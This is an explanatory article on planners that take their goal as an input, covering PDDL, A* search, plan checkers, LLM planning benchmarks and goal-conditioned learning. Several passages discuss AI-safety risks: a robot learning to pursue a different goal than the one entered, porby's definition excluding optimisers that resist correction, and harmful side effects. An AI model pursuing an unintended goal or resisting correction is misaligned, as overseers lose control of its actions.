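# Planners that take any goal at run time, and their safety

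## What a planner with the goal as an input is

A goal-agnostic planner is a program that takes a goal as an input when someone runs it and returns a plan for reaching it. Satellite navigation is an everyday example, because the same software finds a route to whichever address the driver types. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built such programs since the late 1950s. The early ones worked on logical formulas that people wrote by hand. Many later ones rely on trained neural networks, and some now accept a goal in ordinary English because a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) does the planning.

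Accepting any goal makes these planners useful, but it also makes it hard to give assurances about their behaviour. An engineer can study the task of a single-task machine but does not know what people will ask a planner to do, so any assurance has to cover goals that nobody has thought of yet.

### A delivery robot and its planner

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with three drop-off points, B, C and D. The shortest route from its loading bay to B takes 4 steps and leads through a gap so narrow that the robot knocks over a vase. The way round takes 6 steps. The robot's planner is a function of three inputs:

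$$\text{plan} = P(M, s, g)$$

Here $s$ is the current *state*, the program's record of the situation, such as the robot's square and whether the vase is standing. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one square north. The *world model* $M$ predicts which state follows from an action in a given state. The goal $g$ might be the condition "the robot is at B", and the planner returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions.

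Inside $P$, the *search* puts together possible action sequences and runs them through the world model. The *plan evaluator* scores each predicted outcome against $g$, and the search picks the sequence with the best score. Suppose the evaluator favors the sequence with the fewest steps among those that end at B. The direct route takes 4 steps and the way round takes 6, so the search picks the direct route, which knocks over the vase. The program has worked as its designers intended. The world model may have predicted the broken vase, but no term in the score refers to vases, so the prediction made no difference.

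When the operator sends the robot to C instead, $g$ changes and nothing else in the program does.

Practical search procedures break a problem into smaller ones instead of trying every route from end to end. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a program planning a road trip from Los Angeles to Seattle. The program works out legs to places in between, such as Sacramento, and each leg is a route-finding problem with its own destination. The procedure therefore calls itself repeatedly with new goals, even if the user never changes the outer one. Wentworth calls such a procedure *retargetable*, and hopes that researchers can find one inside a trained network and give it a different goal. He explains that serving many goals takes little extra work because the rules of thumb that make search fast depend mostly on the environment.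 For example, straight-line distance is a decent guide on a road map wherever the driver is going.

### Systems with the objective built in

Much of machine learning instead produces a *policy*, a function from the current state directly to an action. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy so that it collects more *reward*, a number that the designers assign to the results of actions. (A *utility function* is more general. It assigns numbers to whole outcomes, higher for better ones, and an agent that maximises utility picks the action with the highest expected utility.) If engineers reward the robot for arriving at B, training shapes the policy around B, and typing "C" does nothing because the policy doesn't take a goal as input.

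Robinson (2021), in *Goal Agnostic Planning using Maximum Likelihood Paths in Hypergraph World Models*, objects that this ties the agent to one set of objectives and throws information away. A robot that learns how valuable each move is for getting to B also sees which corridors connect, but the learned values don't keep those facts in a form it could reuse to get to C.

Robinson's program records how actions change the state but stores no reward. Its three-dimensional table counts how often each action, taken in each state, led to each next state. The program turns these counts into probabilities, then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the chain of actions most likely to reach whichever state the user names. A chain's likelihood is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the program chooses two moves that each succeed nine times in ten (0.81 together)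 over a single move that succeeds seven times in ten. With a thousand states and ten actions, the table needs ten million cells. The program scores chains only by how likely they are to reach the goal, so the vase is no safer than it would be if the program counted steps.

A planner generally needs less work before the run than a trained system, but more during it. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, compares two programs that play Atari video games about equally well. DQN, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, needs a great deal of data and time to train but then plays very fast. IW(1), a search algorithm, needs no training but takes about half a second of computation per move. Geffner says planners can take on a new problem from scratch if they are given a suitable description of it. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with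 Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) contrasts planners, which need knowledge of their environment, with systems that have no model, which can act without that knowledge but have to explore.

A trained system can also take its goal as an input. A *goal-conditioned policy* is a trained function from the current situation and a goal to the next action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents of this type and describes them by their highest failure rate across all goals up to a given complexity. Such a policy can take "C" as its goal, but whether the robot then goes to C depends on what the training produced, which we can't determine by reading the program.

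### From the General Problem Solver to language-model agents

The idea dates back to at least 1957, when Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver at the RAND Corporation. *Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) presented it to an international congress. The user stated a problem and a goal. The program compared the current situation with the goal, looked for an operation that would reduce the difference, and set up a subgoal whenever that operation could not yet be applied. Its successes were modest. According to *The General Problem Solver*, a short teaching note from Middlesex University, the program described in the 1959 paper solved quite a few logic problems.

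Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson brought the approach to robots in 1971 with STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. STRIPS describes each action by listing what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true, and what it makes false. For the delivery robot, "move from the hall to B" requires "robot in hall", adds "robot at B" and deletes "robot in hall". If whoever wrote the action forgot to list the vase, the planner's model does not include it. In 2000, Drew McDermott described a common notation for such problems, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Maria Fox and Derek Long extended in 2003. PDDL keeps the actions in one file and the starting state and goal in another, so changing the destination means editing one line. Robinson criticizes all these systems for relying on people to design the world model, which limits how far they scale.

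Learning takes over part of that labour. *ProWorld* (2026) is a recent planner that works from images, and its goal is an image too: the user supplies a picture of how the scene should look. A neural network turns the picture into a point in an abstract space. For each candidate sequence of $L$ actions the world model predicts the points that the scene would pass through, and the program computes $D_t$, the squared distance from the $t$-th predicted point to the goal. The score to minimise is

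$$C = \beta_T D_L + \beta_b \min_t D_t + \beta_m \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_t$$

The first term measures how far from the goal the sequence ends, the second how close it ever comes, and the third its average distance from the goal. The $\beta$s are weights. A user who supplies a picture hasn't said whether the average matters. But if distance in the abstract space roughly tracks distance in the building, the third term penalises any detour that starts by leading away from the goal, which may well include the way round the vase. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous machines also combines a learned world model with a cost that the planner minimises.

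Experimenters can swap these parts one at a time. *HyperWorld* (2026) tested different learned world models inside the same greedy planner on 30 text-based games. The planner finished 16 games with a model that writes states as sentences, 17 with one that writes them as three-part facts, and 23 with one that keeps related facts together. A random baseline finished 7. When the experimenters kept the last model but removed the term for the model's confidence from the score, the planner finished 28. The sample is small, so the exact gaps deserve little trust, but this last change affected only the plan evaluator. Predicting what a planner will do with a goal therefore requires looking at the score as well as the goal.

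Planners built on language models can take the goal as an ordinary sentence. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of language-model agents that look up information as they work, describes planning as the model's breaking a complex task into smaller subtasks, and warns that the outcomes can be less predictable than those of a fixed workflow. Some designs return partly to the older practice of completing a plan before acting. In *ActionEngine* (2026), a system for operating websites, a language model receives the user's task and a stored state-machine model of the site, then writes a complete program. A separate component runs the program, and another repairs it after failures. A person or a checking program could in principle read the whole plan before it runs. However, the program may call a language model again while it runs, so part of what it will do is undecided when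 the checker reads it.

### Two meanings of "goal-agnostic"

In AI-safety writing, "goal-agnostic" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the planner. It comes from an *FAQ* that the pseudonymous researcher porby published on the forum LessWrong in 2023. Porby calls a system goal-agnostic if it meets two conditions. First, it has no unconditional preferences about states of the external world, and anything it can be said to value concerns only how its outputs depend on its inputs. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. A chance of 0.1% would be far too high, and porby compares the chance required to that of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash.

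Porby's main candidates for the term are language models trained to predict text. The *FAQ* says the term does not mean an optimiser whose goal the user can swap.

A thought experiment shows why the definition needs its second condition. Suppose a switch selects between a machine that does nothing and one that works towards the worst outcomes it can find. The combined machine has no unconditional preference about the world, since everything depends on the switch, but it is still dangerous. Porby pictures a language model as a switch with $10^{500}$ positions, one of which is disastrous. The number is illustrative and isn't based on a measurement.

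One commenter under the *FAQ* proposed a tree search with the evaluation function left blank for the user to fill in. Porby thought a version of this might qualify as goal-agnostic, but cautioned that a bad evaluation function could go poorly and that the demand for negligible risk would constrain the other parts too. In the same discussion, Porby said that a thermostat alone is goal-agnostic, in an uninteresting way, but that a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not, because that system has a preference about the room. Entering a goal therefore makes a new system that is not goal-agnostic.

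The delivery robot's planner behaves the same way. With $g$ empty, it doesn't push the world in any direction. With "B" entered, it drives towards B, through the vase if that route is shorter. One complaint is that the end result is then the same as with a built-in optimiser. Porby replies that operators have to make a goal-agnostic system do harm, whereas a built-in optimiser heads towards harm by default. Porby adds that a good predictor of human text can infer the requirements that a request leaves unstated. These points seem fair for predictors, but they help much less with a bare planner, which infers nothing from a terse goal and which nobody runs without one. For planners, "goal-agnostic" should just mean that the program takes its goal as an input.

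### Three questions about any run

The goal takes several forms between what the operator wants and what the robot does, and something can go wrong each time one form is turned into the next. The *intended goal* is what the person wants. The *entered goal* is the formula, reward function, target state or text that the system receives. The *pursued goal* is the one that best explains what the system does, including in new situations.

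*Is the entered goal the intended one?* The operator may type B but mean C, or may enter "parcel at B" when they wanted a particular colleague to have it by noon. Porby observes that stronger optimisation helps only if the stated target covers what the user cares about, and that the gap between the outcome and what the user wants tends to widen as the optimiser gets stronger or there is more in the environment to exploit. Formal-goal alignment addresses this question by trying to write down, as mathematics, a goal that is safe to maximise.

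A goal-conditioned policy may pursue a different goal from the one entered. In a hand-built planner, an engineer can read the entered goal in the score, and the main worry is an error in the model or the code. An engineer can't read a goal-conditioned policy's goal this way. If drop-off point B had a blue door throughout training, the robot may have learned to go to blue doors, and it would still pass every test in the old building.

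*Is the pursuit acceptable?* The robot can receive the right goal, pursue it and still break the vase on the way. This is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the entered goal neither asks for nor forbids. Side effects are easier to handle with a separate rule than as part of the intended goal. The operator surely wanted the vase whole, but a complete statement of the goal would also have to mention the carpet, the lift doors and the people in the corridor, and the operator would have to write it all out again for C and for D. A rule against breaking things has to be written only once, and it can apply to every plan whatever the destination.

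## Symbolic planners and what is proved about their plans

Symbolic planners such as STRIPS come with stronger assurances than any other goal-agnostic planner. Because they work on facts and actions that someone has written out, one can prove that a plan reaches the goal, or that it is optimal. But these proofs depend on the written description being right, and it may leave out something important, such as the vase.

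### The delivery robot in PDDL

In PDDL a state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. The delivery robot needs facts about where it is and which squares connect. The domain file holds one general action for moving:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))
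```

The words with question marks are variables. The effect adds the robot's new position and, under `not`, deletes the old one. The problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal (the dots stand for the remaining connections):

```
(:objects bay door gap hall r1 r2 r3 r4 r5 B)
(:init (robot-at bay) (connected bay door) (connected door gap) ...)
(:goal (robot-at B))
```

The direct route runs from the bay through the door, the gap and the hall to B. The way round passes through r1 to r5. Not counting the corridors to C and D, the map has ten two-way connections, so the planner gets 20 concrete moves when it fills in the variables of the one general action.

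Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, define such a task by its facts, its actions, an initial state $I$ and a goal $G$. Each action $a$ has a cost along with its three STRIPS lists, here called $pre(a)$, $add(a)$ and $del(a)$. The action is applicable in state $s$ if $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to

$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

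A valid plan is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from $I$ to a state containing every fact in $G$. The plan is valid regardless of what else is true in that state.

### A* search, step by step

Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the A* algorithm in 1968, and Dold and colleagues describe it as the most common approach to optimal planning by heuristic search. A* keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet explored. For each state it records $g$, the lowest cost found so far for reaching it, and $h$, the *heuristic*, which estimates the remaining cost to the goal. A* repeatedly removes the state with the lowest total $f = g + h$ and adds each state that one action leads to from there, unless it has already found a route to that state that costs no more. It stops when it removes a state that satisfies the goal.

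Suppose every move costs 1 and $h$ happens to be the exact number of moves left. The search for B then goes like this:

| Square removed | $g$ | $h$ | $f$ | Squares added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bay | 0 | 4 | 4 | door ($f=4$), r1 ($f=6$) |
| door | 1 | 3 | 4 | gap ($f=4$) |
| gap | 2 | 2 | 4 | hall ($f=4$) |
| hall | 3 | 1 | 4 | B ($f=4$) |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | none, since the goal holds |

A* never explores r1, because getting there takes one move and reaching the goal from there takes at least five more, for a total of at least 6. With no estimate ($h = 0$ everywhere), it would explore outwards from the bay in both directions, covering seven or eight squares before it removed B, instead of four. The difference is trivial on this map, but it determines whether a planner can solve a large problem.

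### Getting the estimate from the goal

Planners compute the estimate $h$ from the action descriptions and the user's goal. A programmer could use distance on the map, but only for goals that don't concern things like parcels or lifts. To compute $h$, planners solve a *relaxed* version of the problem, which is easier because actions never delete facts. A robot that has been at the bay, for example, counts as being there for ever. Because facts only accumulate, the planner can quickly find the easiest way to obtain each one.

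The maximum heuristic, $h^{\max}$, simplifies further by treating a set of facts as only as expensive as its most expensive member. Dold and colleagues give the cost of reaching a set of facts $V$ from state $s$ as

$$h^{\max}(s,V) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \subseteq s \\ \min_{a:\, v \in add(a)} \big(cost(a) + h^{\max}(s, pre(a))\big) & \text{if } V = \{v\} \text{ and } v \notin s \\ \max_{v \in V} h^{\max}(s,\{v\}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

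When the robot starts from the bay and the goal is "robot at B", the formula gives 1 for the door, 2 for the gap, 3 for the hall and 4 for B. These are the true distances, because a robot on a shortest route never needs to return to a place it has left.

The estimate is less exact if the operator wants the parcel at B and the robot back at the bay. Loading and unloading take 1 action each, so the real plan takes 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10 actions. In the relaxed problem the robot still counts as being at the bay after it leaves, so the return trip adds nothing to the estimate. Unloading requires the robot to be at B, which takes 4 actions, and the parcel to be on board, which takes 1. $h^{\max}$ takes the larger number and adds 1 for the unloading, giving 5. A related heuristic, $h_{add}$, adds both numbers and the unloading, giving 6. Summing is often more informative, but it can overestimate. For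 two parcels going to B, it counts the trip twice and gives 12, although a robot that can carry both needs only 8 actions to deliver them.

The same few lines of code produce an estimate for any goal that the facts can express, so no one had to write a new rule of thumb for parcels. This lets one planner serve many goals efficiently.

The estimates can be surprisingly good. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, 2026) compared several ways of predicting the length of a task's shortest plan. On three families of problems, $h_{add}$ ranked the tasks almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.931 (1 would be perfect). Counting the unmet goal facts scored 0.802, and a neural network the researchers built for the purpose scored 0.400. All these tasks were small enough for brute-force search to solve, so the ranking may be worse on harder ones.

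The program therefore uses the entered goal twice, in the heuristic and in the test that ends the search. A bad heuristic can slow the search or lead to a suboptimal plan, but the test still rejects any plan that doesn't reach the goal. A goal-conditioned policy has no such separate test.

### Three guarantees and their conditions

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid. A* is sound because it applies an action only in states where the action's preconditions hold, and stops only in a state where the goal holds. This guarantee assumes the code has no bugs, and it covers only the model described in the files.

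A planner is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A* is complete when the number of states is finite and the heuristic never rules out a state from which a plan exists. It records the states it has visited, so it eventually runs out of new ones, and if its queue empties before it reaches a goal state, no plan exists. This can take a long time, because a problem with $n$ facts has up to $2^n$ states, which is about a trillion for 40 facts. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that allowing numbers to grow without limit makes planning undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

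A search that stops early without finding a plan doesn't prove that no plan exists. Debnath and colleagues limited a breadth-first search to 5,000 states, and it solved 126 of their 200 Blocksworld tasks (puzzles about stacking blocks). They were right to discard the other 74 instead of calling them unsolvable.

A planner is *optimal* if no valid plan has a lower cost than the one it returns. A* needs an *admissible* heuristic for this, one that never exceeds the true remaining cost. $h^{\max}$ is admissible and $h_{add}$ isn't. If a faulty heuristic had estimated that the door was 9 moves from B, the door's total would have been 10, and A* would have returned the 6-step plan through r1, sparing the vase by accident.

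Many planners give up optimality to save time and accept any valid plan. The literature calls this *satisficing* planning.

### Checking a plan, and proving that none exists

A planner is a large, heavily optimised program, so it makes sense to check its output. A *plan checker* is a separate program that does this, given the domain file, the problem file and a finished plan. The standard one is VAL, which Richard Howey and Derek Long described in 2003. It starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, applies the action's effects, and tests the goal at the end. If the plan fails, VAL reports the first bad step and the preconditions that did not hold. If the plan passes, and VAL has no relevant bug, the plan is valid in the model those files define, however it was produced.

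Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. In the robot's building, two moves are available from every square, so there are about a billion sequences of 30 moves, but a checker only has to go through the 30 moves of one plan once. Search avoids most of those sequences on an easy problem, but no known method avoids this exponential growth on every problem. Checking can still take a long time when the plan is very long. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs has over a million moves, and the checker has to follow every one.

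VAL could have bugs too, so researchers have built other validators and proved that these follow a mathematical definition of the planning language. Software checks each step of the proofs. Wang and Abdulaziz cite one such validator for classical planning and one for temporal planning, where actions take time and can overlap.

A plan shows that a goal can be reached, but a planner needs a different kind of evidence to show that no plan exists. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced unsolvability certificates for classical planning in 2017. The planner outputs a proof along with its verdict, and an independent program checks the proof. Suppose the operator sends the robot to D, but D lies behind a locked door that no action opens. The certificate could be the statement "the robot is on one of the ten squares on this side of the door". The checker confirms that the statement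 is true at the start, that no action can make it false, and that it is false in every goal state, which together prove that the robot can't get to D.

Dold and colleagues extend this method to costs, which lets them certify that a plan is optimal. For the robot's trip to B, a suitable statement is "the robot has spent at least as many steps as the distance from the bay to its current square". It holds at the start, when both numbers are 0. Each move adds one step and changes the distance by at most one, so the statement stays true. At B the distance is 4, so no plan reaches B in fewer than 4 steps. In their system, the planner writes such statements as linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. An existing proof checker, VeriPB, can verify them in time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. By their analysis, recording the proof slows A* with $h^{\max}$ by at most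 a constant factor.

Wang and Abdulaziz point out that certificates of unsolvability or optimality can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not. In their own system for temporal planning, they proved the translation into a model-checking problem correct and used a certificate checker that had already been proved correct. The earlier step that fills in the variables has no proof, so it still has to be trusted.

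### What the proofs leave out

For the delivery robot, A* returns the 4-step plan, VAL accepts it, and a certificate proves that it is optimal. The robot still knocks over the vase on its second move. The proofs are correct, but the vase appears in neither file, so no proof about the plan could cover it.

Adding the vase to only one of the files doesn't protect it. If an engineer adds the fact `vase-whole` and writes that entering the gap deletes it, but leaves the goal as it was, the planner still returns the same 4 steps. If the operator adds `vase-whole` to the goal but the model doesn't include the gap's effect on the vase, no action deletes the fact, so the plan passes every check even though carrying it out breaks the vase.

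With both changes, the planner behaves as the operator hoped. When A* reaches the gap, `vase-whole` is gone and no action can restore it, so $h^{\max}$ is infinite. A* drops that route, goes back to r1 and returns the 6-step plan, with a proof that no lower-cost plan gets the robot to B and keeps the vase whole. A constraint in the domain file could replace the addition to the goal, but it too would cover only what the model contains.

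Such omissions can be deliberate. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of planning with a simplified model and leaving the details to the machine that carries out the plan. In its example, an industrial process needs two rounds of work. The machine has to cool for 10 time units between rounds unless the plan includes a special cooling action, and the process can reach a bad state once it has run for 50 units. The planning model contains neither fact, so two flawed plans are valid in it. One starts the second round after 1 unit, which the machine can't do. The other waits 11 units and runs past the 50-unit limit.

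To fix this, they also model the machine and search for a plan that is safe and executable however the machine behaves within that second model. They prove the method sound and complete. This is real progress for engineers who know their machine well, but someone still has to include the cooling time in the second model, just as someone has to include the vase.

### Language models as PDDL planners

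A plan checker works the same way however a plan was produced, so researchers can use one to test plans written by language models. The results were poor until recently, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that this has changed. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, gave each model the PDDL files and one attempt without tools, and counted the plans that VAL accepted. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner.

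| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic, 2023 winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (symbolic, 2023 winner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (symbolic, common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The rise from 0 to 245 is strong evidence against the old claim that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best symbolic planner, Scorpion Maidu, is less conclusive. Gemini solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu across two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches and tightening nuts, but 15 fewer in a domain about coordinating planetary rovers. It also needed far more computation than the symbolic planners, which ran on a single processor core.

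The drop with random names shows that the models still rely partly on what words mean. Debnath and colleagues found the same in an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, whose success on 40 Blocksworld tasks fell from 67.5% to 40% as they renamed everything, even though the shortest plans stayed the same. A language model's plan may therefore be better or worse depending on whether an operator calls a square "gap" or "x7", which can't happen with A*.

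Language models offer none of the three guarantees by themselves. Adding a checker such as VAL provides soundness, because the system can discard every plan the checker rejects. It can't provide completeness or optimality, and if the model fails to produce a valid plan, one may still exist. Some researchers therefore keep the search and use the language model for only part of the work. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) has models write programs that work across a whole domain. Programs that pick each action directly were faster on simple problems, but programs that estimate the value of a state for a search procedure solved harder ones. Other systems use the language model only to translate a request into PDDL, so their guarantees apply to the original request only if the translation is correct.

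The lack of a guarantee matters most when the goal is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, described 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of which had no solution, and checked the answers against PDDL models that the language models never saw. They deliberately chose older language models without training for long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best combination of model and prompt solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, but across all set-ups the systems recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts. In the rest they nearly always tried something anyway. Newer language models may do better, but Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether newer models recognise impossible tasks.

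The best score fell to 40% when the same models could inspect the state and carry out one action at a time, even though they could still have made a complete plan first and then followed it. The agents looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and most failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the model shouldn't decide whether to check, and that a validator should intercept each action before it takes effect. A mistake that would have ended the run would then produce an error message instead, but whether the agents would recover is an open question.

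## Learned planners and the goals they can serve

Symbolic planners need someone to write down the facts and actions. Nobody can do this for a robot that relies on a camera, because no list of effects can describe how thousands of pixels change when a gripper closes on a cup. Learned planners get this knowledge from recorded experience. Engineers can make these planners accept new goals by training a policy that takes the goal as an input, by learning a summary of the environment that can be used to turn a reward function into a policy, or by learning a world model and searching with it. These methods work where PDDL doesn't, but they offer weaker assurances, and each accepts only certain kinds of goals.

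### Training a policy on many goals

A goal-conditioned policy often relies on a *goal-conditioned value function* $Q(s,a,g)$. This estimates how well things will go if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then heads for goal $g$ as best it can. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and each step of delay shrinks that reward by a tenth, so the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is 0.9. After every move, which leads to some next state $s'$, training updates the estimate:

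$$Q(s,a,g) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g \\ \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An untrained robot rarely reaches its goal. Suppose the operator sends the delivery robot to C, but it wanders from the bay through the door, the gap and the hall to B. It gets no reward, so every estimate stays at 0 and it learns nothing from the trip.

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues published a remedy in 2017, called *hindsight experience replay*. The program stores the failed trip and later swaps the goal for a place the robot did reach. With B as the goal, the same trip is a success. Working back from the last move, the update gives:

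| Move | Value with goal C | Value with goal B |
|---|---|---|
| hall to B | 0 | 1 |
| gap to hall | 0 | 0.9 |
| door to gap | 0 | 0.81 |
| bay to door | 0 | 0.729 |

The trip also shows how to reach the door, the gap and the hall. Pairing each move with every place the robot reached afterwards yields 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 training examples. A neural network trained on many such examples can estimate values for pairs of states and goals that it never saw together. This lets the policy pursue new goals, though it may learn to pursue a different goal from the one entered.

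Hindsight relabelling can determine whether a program learns at all. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) trained a standard value-learning program to reach chosen points in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The program failed completely until they added relabelling.

Relabelling does not protect the vase, however. If goals are positions, the relabelled trip counts as a perfect delivery to B even though the robot broke the vase in the gap. If the designer includes the vase's condition in the goal, the trip teaches the robot to reach "at B with the vase broken". The robot learns to reach B with the vase whole only from trips that took the other route.

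Designers also have to choose the family of goals before training. Touati and Ollivier point out that a system trained to reach single target states can't later be given the goal "reach this state and avoid those", because its goal input has no way to specify the states to avoid.

### Turning a reward function into a policy

Another approach is to learn where each policy leads and to decide later how much each result is worth. *Successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues described in 2017, start from a list of quantities that the designer picks. For each policy, the program learns how much of each quantity the robot will accumulate. Ignoring discounting, two policies for the trip to B look like this:

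| Policy | Deliveries to B | Vases broken | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Way round | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A reward function is now a list of weights, one for each column. With weights of 10, 0 and −1, the direct route scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the way round scores 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot goes through the gap. Changing the second weight to −5 lowers the direct route's score to 1, so the robot takes the way round, with no retraining. But the table has no column for the carpet, so no choice of weights can make the robot protect it. Every possible destination also needs its own column.

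Touati and Ollivier removed the hand-picked columns with the *forward-backward representation*. It builds on the discounted time that a policy $\pi$ will spend in each state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

If rewards depend only on the state, the value of an action under $\pi$ is the sum of $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s')$ over all states $s'$. $M^{\pi}$ doesn't depend on the reward, so a program can learn it before anyone has chosen a goal. Storing it exactly for every policy would take far too much space. The program therefore approximates it with two learned vectors of $d$ numbers each:

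$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\, b(s')\, \rho(s')$$

The forward vector $F$ describes where the robot is heading, and the backward vector $b$ describes how to get to $s'$. (Touati and Ollivier write $B$ for $b$, which would be easy to confuse with the drop-off point.) The factor $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data, and $z$ is a label that picks out one policy from a large family. Putting this approximation into the formula for the value gives

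$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\, r(s')\, b(s')$$

So the vector $z_r$ holds everything the system uses about the reward. Each policy $\pi_z$ is labeled by a vector $z$ of the same kind and always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$. When the user supplies a reward function, the program computes $z_r$ by averaging $r(s')\,b(s')$ over stored states, then runs the policy with that label, with no search at any step. This policy is optimal because in every state it takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, so no change of action could improve it.

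For the goal "be at B", the label is simply $b(\text{B})$. To keep the robot out of the gap, the operator can enter

$$z = b(\text{B}) - \lambda\, b(\text{gap})$$

Touati and Ollivier show example runs in which agents with labels of this form reached a target and avoided forbidden positions, in mazes and in Ms. Pac-Man. They give no success rates for these runs. The number $\lambda$ is the penalty for entering the gap, so if the operator sets it too low, the robot will enter the gap and break the vase.

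#### What the optimality theorem assumes

Touati and Ollivier prove that if training makes the approximation exact, the selected policy is optimal for every bounded reward function. If the approximation is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the policy's expected return falls short of optimal by at most $3\varepsilon\,\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and an error of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.3, where the maximum possible return is 100.

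Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, doubt that training comes close to this ideal. They show that an exact representation needs $d$ to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot moving through continuous space. For any smaller $d$, the value estimates are arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. Convergence is also uncertain, because $F$ and the policy depend on each other, so the usual proof for value learning doesn't apply.

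Zheng and colleagues' alternative learns the two vectors for just one policy, the one that collected the data, and makes a single improvement to that policy when given the reward. The result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it performed 24% better on average across ten control domains. I take this as a sign that the original theorem describes a training outcome that engineers seldom reach.

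A small $d$ also makes the goal less precise. In a simple maze with $d = 25$, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its target. A $d$ of about 100 was enough for navigating Ms. Pac-Man from the screen image. But the system treats any part of a reward that is uncorrelated with $b$ as zero, so a penalty for something small and local, like one gap in one corridor, could disappear.

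The phrase "without rewards" also needs qualification. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls forward-backward training "pseudo reward-free", because the program must draw labels $z$ during training, each of which stands for a task. Touati and Ollivier draw them from a bell curve, which may not resemble the tasks that users will set. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) concludes that the resulting features are not necessarily the best ones if the likely tasks are known. It also identifies the assumption that the reward function is fully known when the run starts. This matters for safety because, if the operator is unsure which of two rewards is right, the system pursues whatever scores best on average and has no incentive to find out more.

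### LeCun's objective-driven design

The third approach keeps the search and learns only the world model. Yann LeCun's architecture is the best-known proposal for building a whole agent this way. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) divides it into six modules. The world model, the cost module (which evaluates plans) and the actor (which runs the search) do the planning. Perception estimates the current state of the world, short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

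The score has a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which stay the same for every task. For a plan of $T$ steps with predicted states $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_T$, the actor minimises

$$\text{task}(\hat{s}_T, g) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{guardrail}(\hat{s}_t)$$

The task cost applies to the final state, and the guardrail cost applies to every state along the way. A guardrail against broken vases would therefore penalize a direct route that breaks a vase, whatever destination the operator chose, as long as the world model predicts the breakage. This does not show that such fixed costs can make every plan safe.

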